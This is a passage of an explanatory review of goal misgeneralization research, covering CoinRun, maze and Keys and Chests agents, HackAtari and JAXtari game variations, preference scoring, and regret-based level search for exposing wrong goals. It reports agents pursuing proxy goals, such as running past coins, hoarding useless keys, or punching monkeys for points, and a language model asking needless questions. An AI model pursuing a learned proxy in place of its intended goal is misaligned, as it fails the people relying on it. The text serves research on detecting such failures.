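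These results make the original finding harder to generalise. If the test had used a green line instead of a red one, researchers could have concluded that many agents follow shape, and Brown and Young did find in later mazes that shape usually outweighs colour. The results also show the value of testing more than one agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed, and just one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. As a baseline, they measured how often an agent heading for a visible line stepped on an invisible object. This happened about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80 per cent of the time as a full preference.

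### Keys and Chests

In CoinRun and the mazes, pursuing the proxy earned as much reward throughout training as pursuing the intended goal. In Keys and Chests, however, collecting keys earns nothing by itself. The agent is rewarded for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting as many as possible was a good strategy. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the ratio, so that there were twice as many keys as chests.

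In the new levels, only half of the keys were useful, but the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen. The agent may have learned about keys more easily because it came across them more often than it earned a reward.

The average reward was much lower with many keys than in training. That comparison alone is weak evidence, because the maximum reward depends on how many keys and chests there are and may differ between the two settings. Measuring regret would correct for this. The detours are stronger evidence, because they delay the reward and so reduce the discounted return whatever the maximum is.

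### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

Changing the contrast of the images in CoinRun caused a capability failure in Langosco and colleagues' experiment. Their formal test for distinguishing such failures from wrong goals compares agent and device probabilities, and is based on a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

The method builds on an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining a thing by its mechanism from explaining it by its goals. The path of a falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground. With a program that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its network's weights. Orseau and colleagues turned this into a comparison of two probabilities for a path τ:

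p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals R, and the second over possible devices d. The weights η express how plausible each one is before anyone has seen the path. In the grid worlds of both papers, an agent takes a best step towards its goal with probability 1 − ε and another step otherwise, and the calculation averages over all values of ε. A device is a table that determines the next move from the previous move and the kind of square ahead. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

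P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ))

Langosco and colleagues tried this on four kinds of path in a 20×20 grid. In the table, a smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable path.

| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
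| Mostly random after the start has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method clearly separates the aimless path from the other three, but it can't distinguish the second path from the fourth because both are directed at some goal. Telling those two apart requires looking at the reward. The researchers wrote these paths themselves to imitate each kind of behaviour, so the experiment checks the definition on clear cases and does not diagnose a trained network.

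The result depends on the list of goals the observer starts with. For example, suppose an object that is already facing right takes ten more steps to the right across empty squares. With the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, the device mixture gives this path a probability of

3! × 10! / 13! = 1/286

Suppose also that only one of N equally plausible goals makes each of these steps the single best one, and that the path is so unlikely under the other goals that we can ignore them. The agent mixture then gives the path a probability of 1/(11N). With 4 possible goals, that is 1/44, and the probability that the object is an agent is about 0.87. With 100 possible goals, it is 1/1,100, and the probability that the object is an agent falls to about 0.21 for the same path. The result for a simple proxy such as "run right" is especially sensitive to the number of possible goals, because a simple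 device can produce the same behavior. Paths that wind around obstacles are harder to explain without a goal.

Besides the difficulty of choosing a prior and the computation required, Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that systems of several agents do not fit naturally into the scheme. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition requires low reward but does not formally specify what counts as low.

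*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic objection to defining goals by behaviour. If a mouse cannot get any cheese, every path serves the goal of getting it equally well, so wandering is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. The same problem arose in the corridor when the cheese blocked the way to cell 5 and every policy became optimal for the proxy. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) proposes a newer measure and gives algorithms for computing how strongly behaviour is directed at a known goal or at one of a class of goals, but someone still has to choose which goals to consider.

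### Changes to time, skill and company

Shah and colleagues often exposed a wrong goal by changing a variable that a level designer might not think of as part of the level. Their monster gridworld is a 14×14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for each collision with a monster. If it has a shield when it collides, it loses no points, and the shield and the monster both disappear. Shields are therefore useful only while monsters remain.

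One group of agents trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples. They still collected some apples, so their goal was somewhere between the intended one and "always prefer shields". Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps behaved almost the same as agents trained in episodes of 200. If the test episodes had also lasted 25 steps, a tester could have rearranged the objects in the grid thousands of times without noticing the problem.

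In the tree gridworld, nobody changed the environment between training and test. The agent learned continuously in a 10×10 grid with up to ten trees and earned 1 point for each tree it chopped. With n trees left, a new one grew at each step with probability

max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

The growth rate is about 0.29 with nine trees, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. At first the agent was so unskilled that chopping faster always increased its reward. Then it became good enough to clear almost all the trees in most copies of the environment, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the agent never recovered.

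The agent's own progress caused this shift, but a tester could still have looked for it in advance. Shah and colleagues saved policies from different stages of learning and placed them in grids set up by hand with one to ten trees, where each chopped tree grew back at once. The policy from around the first peak in reward still sought out trees when the grid had only one to three, a tendency that matters later in learning.

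The agent with the coloured spheres is the least artificial of these reinforcement-learning cases, because the researchers did not design its training to produce a wrong goal. In training, its expert partner sometimes disappeared during an episode, so the agent had to remember the route. Training also rewarded the network for predicting the partner's position, although following the partner earned nothing directly. For the test, the researchers kept the partner present throughout and varied its behaviour. The agent's creators had suggested training with a wider range of partners as a remedy.

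The arithmetic example shows that changing the right variable may not expose a wrong goal if the tester picks the wrong values. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values before giving the answer. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns. With none, it asked questions such as "What's 6?", as if it had learned to ask at least one question before answering. A tester who tried only one and three unknowns would have found nothing wrong.

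### Random variety did not help until the right variable changed

The CoinRun agents had plenty of variety in their training levels. In the original Procgen experiments, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed up to 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on their training levels. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000. In their replication, Shah and colleagues had almost 100 million levels available for training, and their agents still ran past the coin.

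They then changed one number in the generator so that it placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, instead of always at the end. Agents trained this way also collected coins in the rest of the level, where no coin had appeared during training. The change added far less visual variety than another million seeds might have, but it broke the correlation between the coin and the end of the level.

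It is less clear how far the variable must move. A fifth of the level was enough in CoinRun, but the region had to be quite large in Langosco and colleagues' maze. The games may not be the only reason for this difference, because the two studies also used different training algorithms and Shah and colleagues' agents had a memory.

These experiments cannot show how often a feature that stays fixed during training leads to a wrong goal, because the researchers designed most of them to produce a wrong goal and knew in advance which feature to change. Shah and colleagues suggest estimating what fraction of such features cause goal misgeneralization when they vary at test time. If the fraction is low, a tester who does not know which feature to change would have to try many harmless changes for each one that reveals a wrong goal.

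### A remedy that had seen the test levels

Researchers who know which change reveals a wrong goal may be tempted to use that change both to develop a remedy and to test the remedy. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) describe using a proprietary method called ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation") in *CoinRun*. It begins with an agent trained in the usual way, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent then explores 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and saves the images from its first 50 steps in each.

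ACE compares these images with those from training and constructs two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person looks at an example of each and picks the correct one. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps with the chosen reward function, in levels where the coin has been moved. A "prudent" version skips the human choice and uses the average of the two reward functions.

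The final test used 50,000 other levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple policy that always moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE | 71.70% |

The simple policy's high score again shows why a baseline for accidental pickups matters. ACE scored 16.20 percentage points above that baseline, and the standard agent scored 3.63 above it. The agents' behaviour is consistent with this difference. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down at the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back to fetch the coin. ACE recovered the right goal without any reward from the new levels, which is an achievement because adding random coins to ordinary training requires the reward in those levels.

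But the agent scored 71.70 per cent on levels that, although new, varied in the same way as those it had already explored and trained on. The score therefore cannot be compared with those from the experiments of Langosco and colleagues in which agents met the moved coin for the first time. Armstrong and colleagues also calculated their baseline differently. The gain is harder to interpret because no comparison agent had the same extra training on levels of this kind while still pursuing the old goal. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better skills on those levels, although 100,000 steps is little next to the original 200 million.

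More importantly, people had already worked out what to vary. ACE could separate the coin from the right-hand end of the level because the researchers gave it levels where the coin was somewhere else. Fifty levels with differently coloured walls would not have helped. Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, who founded the company behind ACE, presented it as a step towards safer robots and cars, which may encounter a change only once. Kahn (2023) reported in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI* that Armstrong had seen good progress with about 25 examples, but that finding the right goal at the first unfamiliar example was still an aim.

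Trinh and colleagues kept this advantage separate in their own CoinRun experiments. They used the name "skylines" for their two controllers that had trained directly on levels with moved coins, and described such access as unrealistic for most applications. The skylines far outperformed every other way of deciding when to ask for help. The best method without that access did only about as well as asking at random moments. Even the methods without it relied on an expert that had trained on moved coins, as a stand-in for a human supervisor. A held-out test of ACE would need a similar separation. The agent could explore levels with moved coins, but its final score would have to come from a change that neither it nor its developers had used, such as a second object at the right-hand end.

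## Large sets of human-written variations

The experiments with coins, cheese and keys tested suspicions that researchers already had. A tester with no particular proxy in mind can instead run a trained agent in many variations of an environment and look at where it goes wrong. HackAtari is a collection of such variations for games of the Atari 2600, an early home console. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 50 variations of 16 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 224 variations of more than 33 games and uses some of them to compare trained agents with people.

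### Changing a game through its memory

Researchers usually train agents on Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment, a program that imitates the Atari console. The games' source code is proprietary, so a tester cannot edit the rules directly. HackAtari instead overwrites the console's working memory while the game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing 0 into all of them turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and setting them all to the same number makes the cars drive at the same speed.

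Finding the right memory cell to change takes some investigation. Pong stores the position of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50, but the game rewrites cell 50 at every step, so only a change to cell 21 moves the paddle. HackAtari can make its edits at every step or once at the start of an episode, for example to load a different maze. It can also replace the reward.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

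In Pong, two players use paddles to hit a ball back and forth, and each scores when the other misses. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the paddle's height closely follows the ball's, and an agent can use either to decide where to go. Earlier work by members of the same group found that agents rely on the opponent's paddle. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agents' choices did not reveal this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that watches the ball.

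A variation called "lazy enemy" breaks the correlation. While the ball is travelling towards the agent, HackAtari keeps writing the opponent's previous height back into memory, so the opponent stands still until the agent has hit the ball. The scoring rules stay the same. Blüml and colleagues compared several kinds of agent, including some trained with the algorithms DQN and IMPALA. In the table, a score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when one side reaches 21 points.

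| Player | Original game | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN agent | 19 | −15 |
| PPO agent | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA agent | 9 | 6 |
| People with little practice | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random actions | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Delfosse and colleagues describe the Pong result as goal misgeneralization, but the scores could have another explanation. The agent may have learned a proxy goal, lining up its paddle with the opponent's, or it may have lost its skill because the whole scene looked unfamiliar once the opponent stopped moving. In either case, it would miss many balls. Recording how closely the agent's paddle follows the opponent's paddle and the ball would help to distinguish the two explanations.

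### Why most variations make the game easier

A drop in score is weak evidence that an agent learned the wrong goal if the new game is harder, because a player with the right goal would also do worse. Most HackAtari variations therefore simplify the game or leave its difficulty about the same. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs up to her joey, one variation removes the monkeys and coconuts that can kill her. In a Frostbite variation, the ice blocks, which normally drift, stand still in a line. In a Space Invaders variation, the player's shields are one to three pixels further right, which people often do not notice.

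Blüml and colleagues checked these judgements of difficulty by recruiting people online to play 15 games and one variation of each. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its variation for another 15. Of the 160 people who completed the study, they kept 128 after excluding those who had stopped playing or reported technical problems. Another passage gives the number as 134, with at least eight per game, and does not explain the difference.

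To compare players of very different skill, the researchers calculated a relative change in performance:

change = [(S_var − R_var) − (S_orig − R_orig)] / |S_orig − R_orig|

S is the player's score and R is the score from random actions, each measured in the variation or in the original game. A change of −100 per cent means that the player does no better than chance in the variation. In Pong, the change is about −85 per cent for the PPO agent, −10 per cent for IMPALA and +55 per cent for people. Subtracting the random score matters when a variation makes points easier to get. In one variation of Bowling, for instance, the PPO agent's score rose from 67 to 80, but random actions scored 90.

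People's scores rose sharply in 11 of the 15 games and noticeably in two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changes the maze. The researchers suggest that participants were tired by then or had memorised a safe route through the first maze.

This control is better than a designer's guess, but it has weaknesses. Everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The averages are also uncertain because so few people played each game. In Frostbite, the average rose from 1,373 to 7,540, but the 95 per cent interval for the second figure runs from 1,369 to 15,306. The result for Kangaroo is much clearer, as the average rose from 460 to 2,431 and the two intervals do not overlap.

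The control also shows only that a change is easy for people. Someone who has played Boxing for half an hour can still recognise their boxer after it is recoloured red. A network trained on 200 million frames, more than 900 hours of play, may never have encountered a red boxer and may no longer recognise the character it controls.

### How much the agents lost

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games with one to four variations each. The paper lists 32 variations, although one passage says 30. IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 variations that people also played, and the other algorithms that learn from the screen image lost even more. Across the larger set, IMPALA's average performance was still above expert human level, and Pong was one of the games in which it still performed well.

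The researchers chose the 15 variations because they expected people to cope with them and most agents did badly in them, so these figures do not measure how often an arbitrary change makes an agent fail. In the larger set, the PPO agent's raw score went up in six of the 32 variations. Repainting all the bricks in Breakout red hardly changed the agent's score (391 points before, 413 after), but painting the paddle and the ball red reduced it to 4.

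Agents that receive information about objects did somewhat better. Some get a list of the objects on the screen with their positions and sizes, and others get an image with the background masked out. Changes of colour had little effect on them. SCoBots, which choose actions with a decision tree over such object properties, lost less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to the gameplay still caused large losses.

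A list of objects gives the agent the positions of the ball and both paddles but does not indicate which one to follow, so agents with this input can also learn the Pong shortcut. The form of the input may still affect which cue an agent learns to use. PPO agents that saw Pong with the background masked out scored 12 against the lazy opponent, while the ordinary PPO agent scored −15.

Blüml and colleagues believe that an agent trained only on the original game probably has the right goal if it solves enough variations. This holds only if some of the variations break the correlation between the proxy and that goal. The researchers also warn that as the collection becomes popular, developers may tune their agents to the published variations, which would then no longer serve as a held-out test.

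### What a low score leaves open

As a second control in their 2024 experiments, Delfosse and colleagues trained some PPO agents directly on the variations, which shows whether such agents can learn them at all.

| Game and variation | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on variation | Trained and tested on variation | People: original, then variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
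| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7, −12.2 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6, −12.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592, 6,149 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7, 29.3 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344, 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320, 50,000 |

In the first four games, the agents could learn the variation, so the drop comes from what they had learned in the original. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even agents trained on the easier version scored zero. People climbed to the end of the level, but the PPO agents had probably never got that far in training and so had never received the reward for it. A zero in these games shows that the agent cannot find the remaining points, which could happen whatever goal it had learned.

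The intended goal in Kangaroo is also open to question. The game awards points for punching monkeys, and some agents do this instead of rescuing the joey. Blüml and colleagues describe these agents as misaligned with human goals, but the fault may lie in the reward.

A score may reveal little even when the change to a game is simple, as in Freeway. When HackAtari stopped all the cars, people's average rose from 17.7 to 35.8 crossings, while the PPO agent's score fell from 31 to about 8. When the cars stopped at the edge, the same agent scored 39. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, scoring 35 in the first case and 11 in the second. A chicken that fails to cross may be waiting for a car to move, stuck behind one, or moving at random because it has never seen traffic stand still. The tester has to watch what the chicken does to tell which explanation is right.

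The drop in score is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate. In Boxing, the PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1 when its own boxer turned red. Random actions score about 1, so this looks more like a capability failure, but an agent that skilfully pursued some other goal could get the same score.

### Measuring choices

Brown and Young avoided this problem by recording which of two objects their agents went to. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 pairs. An episode ended when the agent reached either object, or after 200 steps if it reached neither. An agent that reaches neither object may have lost its skill, while one that regularly walks to the same object shows both skill and a preference.

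The researchers summarised these choices with Elo scores, the system that chess players use for rankings. Each object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If an agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could describe its choices. The scores correctly predicted 89.7 per cent of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, so 24 numbers per agent captured most of what 276 comparisons had shown. This worked even though the objects included a colour and two shapes that these agents had not encountered in training.

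The agents preferred shape to colour only on average. The agent trained to reach a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. A tester who tried only one of these shapes could have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Most of these agents had gone through two stages of training. Brown and Young first trained 12 agents, each to reach one kind of object. They then retrained copies of each on eight goals, which produced another 96 agents. Preferences from the first stage often remained after the second. An agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then retrained to reach a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither.

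Earlier training could also prevent an agent from learning new preferences. When both goals were red, the second stage strengthened the preference for red, and the agent valued the new shape much less than an agent trained only on the second goal. A plausible reason is that going to red objects already earned the reward, so the agent had little pressure to learn the new shape.

To predict such effects, the researchers developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, which change during a simulated training run. The value of an object g is

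v_g = g · Sw

where g lists the object's colour and shape, and the table S describes how readily the network learns each feature and which features it confuses. The higher the value, the more likely the agent is to go to the object. In the simplest version, training continues until the value of the goal reaches a fixed level, 1/τ. This changes the value of any other object o by

Δv_o = [(o · SSᵀg) / (g · SSᵀg)] × (1/τ − v_g)

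The fraction in square brackets measures how similarly the network treats the two objects. With the fitted numbers, the similarity to a red cross is about 0.63 for a blue cross and about 0.29 for a red diamond. Training on red crosses therefore raises the value of a blue cross about twice as much as that of a red diamond.

The formula also explains why old goals persist. Suppose all values start at zero and the agent trains on blue diamonds until their value reaches 1.43 (1/τ for the fitted τ), then on red crosses until their value reaches 1.43 too. The two objects have almost nothing in common, so the second stage lowers the value of blue diamonds only to about 1.30. In a maze with both, the model predicts that an agent that reaches one of them will choose the red cross only about 53 per cent of the time. The second stage contained no blue diamonds, so it gave the agent no reason to stop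 going to them.

Brown and Young fitted the full model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. Using the same 57 parameters for every agent, the model identified the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of clear cases. A version given only the last training stage did so in 77.3 per cent, and a version given both stages but not their order did so in 87.1 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from including the earlier goal.

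Anyone who designs tests from the latest environment alone can miss this effect. A person or a language model shown only mazes with red crosses might think of changing the cross's colour, shape or position, but would have no reason to add a blue diamond, the object most likely to draw this agent away. The designer also needs a description of the earlier training. It is unclear how strong the effect is in other settings, because these experiments used a single network design in small mazes and trained each agent with only one random seed.

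### Rewriting the games' source code

HackAtari cannot move the ladders in Kangaroo because their positions are not stored in memory. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) removed this limit by rewriting 45 Atari games from scratch in JAX, a system for fast computation on graphics processors. A tester can now replace part of a game's code before the game starts or change the game's state after each step. For example, a tester can remove the monkeys from Kangaroo by replacing the game's monkey routine with one short function that does nothing.

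The list of modifications for Kangaroo has 25 entries. They include mirroring the ladders, adding a fourth ladder, starting the player on the second floor and making the joey look like a monkey. Several of these could test which goal an agent has learned. With mirrored ladders, for example, an agent that looks for a ladder would behave differently from one that walks to where the ladder used to be. A rewritten game can thus include levels that distinguish between goals and that no edit to the original game's memory could produce.

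The rewritten games also run much faster. On one graphics processor, a PPO agent can complete 100 million steps of training from images in under an hour. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on 15 of the games and tested them on the modified versions, which took two processor-hours in total. Scores fell in most cases, including in some simplified games and some where only the objects' appearance had changed.

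The rewritten games may differ from the originals in small details, and 22 of the 45 have no modifications yet. The researchers also caution that not every modification is a meaningful test, since some change the objective or the best strategy. In one version of Kangaroo, touching the bell kills the player. An agent that still goes to the bell may be following the old rules correctly, so its low score is not evidence that it learned the wrong goal.

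The JAXtari paper reports using language models to check the rewritten games, but does not attribute any of the modifications to them. One model extracted the rules from manuals and documentation, and another flagged anything in the code that those rules did not explain. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo and normally loses a block for reversing the direction of the ice. The second model flagged that the code dropped this penalty once the igloo was complete, and people confirmed that the original game does the same. Finding an undocumented rule is related to finding a feature worth varying, but the researchers did not ask the model which features an agent might wrongly rely on.

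## Automated level search without a language model

People had to think of every variation in HackAtari and JAXtari. A program can also search for revealing levels by running the agent in many levels and keeping the ones with the highest regret. Nobody has to guess which wrong goal the agent has learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran such searches during training in three maze games. The searches often prevented the agent from learning a wrong goal that ordinary training produced, but they failed when the generator never made a level that distinguished the wrong goal from the intended one and when the program estimated regret badly.

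### Sampling, replaying and editing levels

Domain randomization is the usual way to train on varied levels, and it involves no search. Before each update, the program draws a new batch of levels from a fixed generator, runs the agent in them and trains it on the results. If one in a thousand of the generator's levels separates the intended goal from the proxy, about one in a thousand training levels will too, regardless of what the agent has learned so far.

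Prioritized level replay keeps a store of levels that are worth revisiting. In its original form, *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), it scored a level by the average size of the errors in the agent's predictions of its own return. An unexpectedly good result counted as much as an unexpectedly bad one. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, replaced this score with an estimate of regret. Their program switches at random between two steps:

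1. Draw new levels from the generator, run the agent in them without training it, and store the levels with the highest estimated regret.
2. Draw levels from the store, train the agent on them and update their estimates.

The agent therefore learns nothing from new levels until they have entered the store. This looks wasteful, but Jiang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for it. Suppose a share p of the training levels maximises regret and the rest are random. When neither side can improve further, the agent's worst-case regret may exceed the lowest achievable value by up to

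2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half of the training levels are random, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. If all of them come from the store, the gap disappears.

Replay can only choose among levels that the generator produces. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds a third step. After the agent trains on a stored level, the program makes a few random changes to that level, such as adding or removing a wall. It then runs the agent in the edited level and stores the level if the regret is high. In the original experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms and built complicated mazes. Agents trained with ACCEL solved nearly all of a set of mazes designed by people, while agents trained with replay alone solved fewer than 80 per cent.

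ACCEL assumes that a small edit changes regret only a little. When an agent has learned a wrong goal, this is true of some edits but not others. If the cheese is far from the corner, moving one wall usually has little effect on the regret of a mouse that heads for the corner, so ACCEL can turn one revealing level into hundreds. But moving the cheese out of the corner may raise regret from zero to almost 1 in a single edit. Until that edit happens, the scores don't show that the search is close to a revealing level.

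### Estimating the best possible return

Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which is rarely known. A program can instead use the best return that any agent has achieved. In Pong with the lazy opponent, agents trained on that variation outscored those trained on the original game by 30.7 points, so the regret of the agents trained on the original game was at least that large. This estimate misses any reward that no agent has found. In Kangaroo without dangers, for example, it gives zero because neither group of agents scored, although people did well.

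Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimators that subtract the agent's current average return in a level from a benchmark. Max-latest's benchmark is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level, while oracle-latest's is the exact maximum, which a solver computes.

For example, suppose a mouse always goes to the corner, the cheese is 10 steps away in the other direction, and the discount factor is 0.999. The best possible return is 0.999⁹, or about 0.99, and the solver computes this as the mouse's regret. The max-latest estimate is zero because the mouse has never earned anything in this level. If the mouse once wanders onto the cheese at step 30, the benchmark becomes 0.97, and the estimate rises to nearly that value while the average return stays close to zero. The max-latest estimate therefore depends on whether the mouse has reached the cheese by chance.

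Keys and Chests needs a more complex solver than a simple maze does, because the best route depends on the order in which the mouse collects keys and opens chests. The solver evaluates 21,600 possible orders for each level and picks the best one.

### Three mazes with a controlled share of distinguishing levels

Each environment was a 13×13 maze with two level generators, one for levels in which the proxy goal works and one for levels that are mostly distinguishing. The researchers mixed levels from the two, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. They tested the trained agents on 256 levels from the second generator.

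| Environment | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

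These shares depend on how easily an agent learns the proxy. In CoinRun, 2 per cent had been enough. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers made the dish more prominent by repeating its position in six layers of the agent's observation, compared with one for the cheese. When the dish also had only one layer, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares.

Search reduced the share of distinguishing levels that training needed. In Cheese in the Corner, every search method was robust when 1 per cent of the generator's levels were distinguishing, and some were robust at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact solver was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested. Training runs in the two cheese environments lasted 200 million steps, which covers about 1.6 million levels under domain randomization. At the lowest share, about 16 of those levels would be distinguishing.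 ACCEL drew roughly the same number of new levels from the generator, so it must have made more distinguishing levels by editing the few it found.

The agents with low scores had learned a wrong goal rather than lost their skills. They did well in ordinary levels, and in the distinguishing levels they still reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

Longer training was a poor substitute for search. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization ran for 1.5 billion steps and eventually overcame the proxy at a share of 0.1 per cent. At lower shares the extra steps helped little, and most search methods did better within 200 million steps. In the two cheese environments, a search run took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, while a domain randomization run took 40.

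The researchers also searched for levels with the lowest return, which does not require estimating the best possible return. For most training mixtures in Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was unreachable in around 80 per cent of the stored levels, compared with 18 per cent of the generator's ordinary levels. The agents did not learn to solve even ordinary mazes.

Even agents trained with regret-based search failed at some cheese positions. The researchers took one agent from each training configuration in Cheese in the Corner and tested it in 122 copies of a maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some agents did well in most positions but failed in a few, so a tester who tried just one new position could have missed the problem.

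### When the generator never makes the right change

In the main experiments, ACCEL could move walls and the mouse's starting position, but it could not move the cheese out of the corner or separate it from the dish. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL could not change the number of keys or chests. Replay could therefore select distinguishing levels, and ACCEL could copy them, only if the generator produced some.

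The researchers then changed how ACCEL edits levels. Each edited level received 12 changes, and in one version the last change always moved the cheese to a random cell. In Cheese on a Dish it also moved the dish, and in Keys and Chests it randomly made either keys or chests scarce. With these edits, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels even when the generator produced none, and it could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal. In another version, when the generator rarely produced distinguishing levels, the last change usually turned the level back into an ordinary one. This version did worse than the main one, which could copy a distinguishing level and keep what made it useful.

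The successful version shows that regret can pick out the right levels once an edit can create them, but not that a search can discover what to edit. The researchers already knew that the cheese's position mattered and made sure every edited level included a change to it. The test levels also varied the cheese's position, so they did not test an unfamiliar kind of change.

Search can partly make up for distinguishing levels that differ too little from the ordinary ones. In a further experiment, the distinguishing training levels placed the cheese only within a small square at the corner of the maze. Whatever the size of the square, agents trained with domain randomization did badly when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but search methods sometimes produced agents that fetched it from any position.

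### How poor estimates misled ACCEL

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization with the max-latest estimator but succeeded with the exact solver, so the failure came from the estimate. A distinguishing level has three chests instead of the ordinary ten, so a mouse carrying a key is less likely to find one by accident and achieve a high return. The estimated maximum return then stays too low, which makes the estimated regret too small. This error seems to have harmed ACCEL more than plain replay because ACCEL's edits multiplied the wrongly chosen levels.

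*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in a simulated robot navigation task. It examined 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent always failed to those it always solved. MaxMC, the estimator on which max-latest is based, was slightly correlated with the agent's success rate and not at all with how much the agent could still learn. Searches that use such scores can spend much of their time on levels the agent has already mastered.

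Rutherford and colleagues proposed selecting levels by learnability instead:

learnability = p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate in the level. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. This simple rule beat replay and ACCEL in four environments. For finding wrong goals, however, it has an obvious weakness. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a success rate of zero in the levels that best expose it. Their learnability is therefore zero, the same as that of a level in which walls surround the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

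*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* tests a newer estimate of regret, maximised negative advantage, in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal. The estimate is based on moments when the agent predicted more reward than it went on to get. Only a few random mazes require the key, much as only a few levels may be distinguishing. Replay did extremely poorly with the two usual estimators and much better with the new one. Selecting levels by learnability also did poorly.

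A mouse that expects a reward in an empty corner might well get a high score on this measure, although the study did not test for wrong goals. But the method excludes impossible levels by setting the score to zero if the agent has never solved the level, so it would also discard a solvable level in which the mouse ignores the cheese every time.

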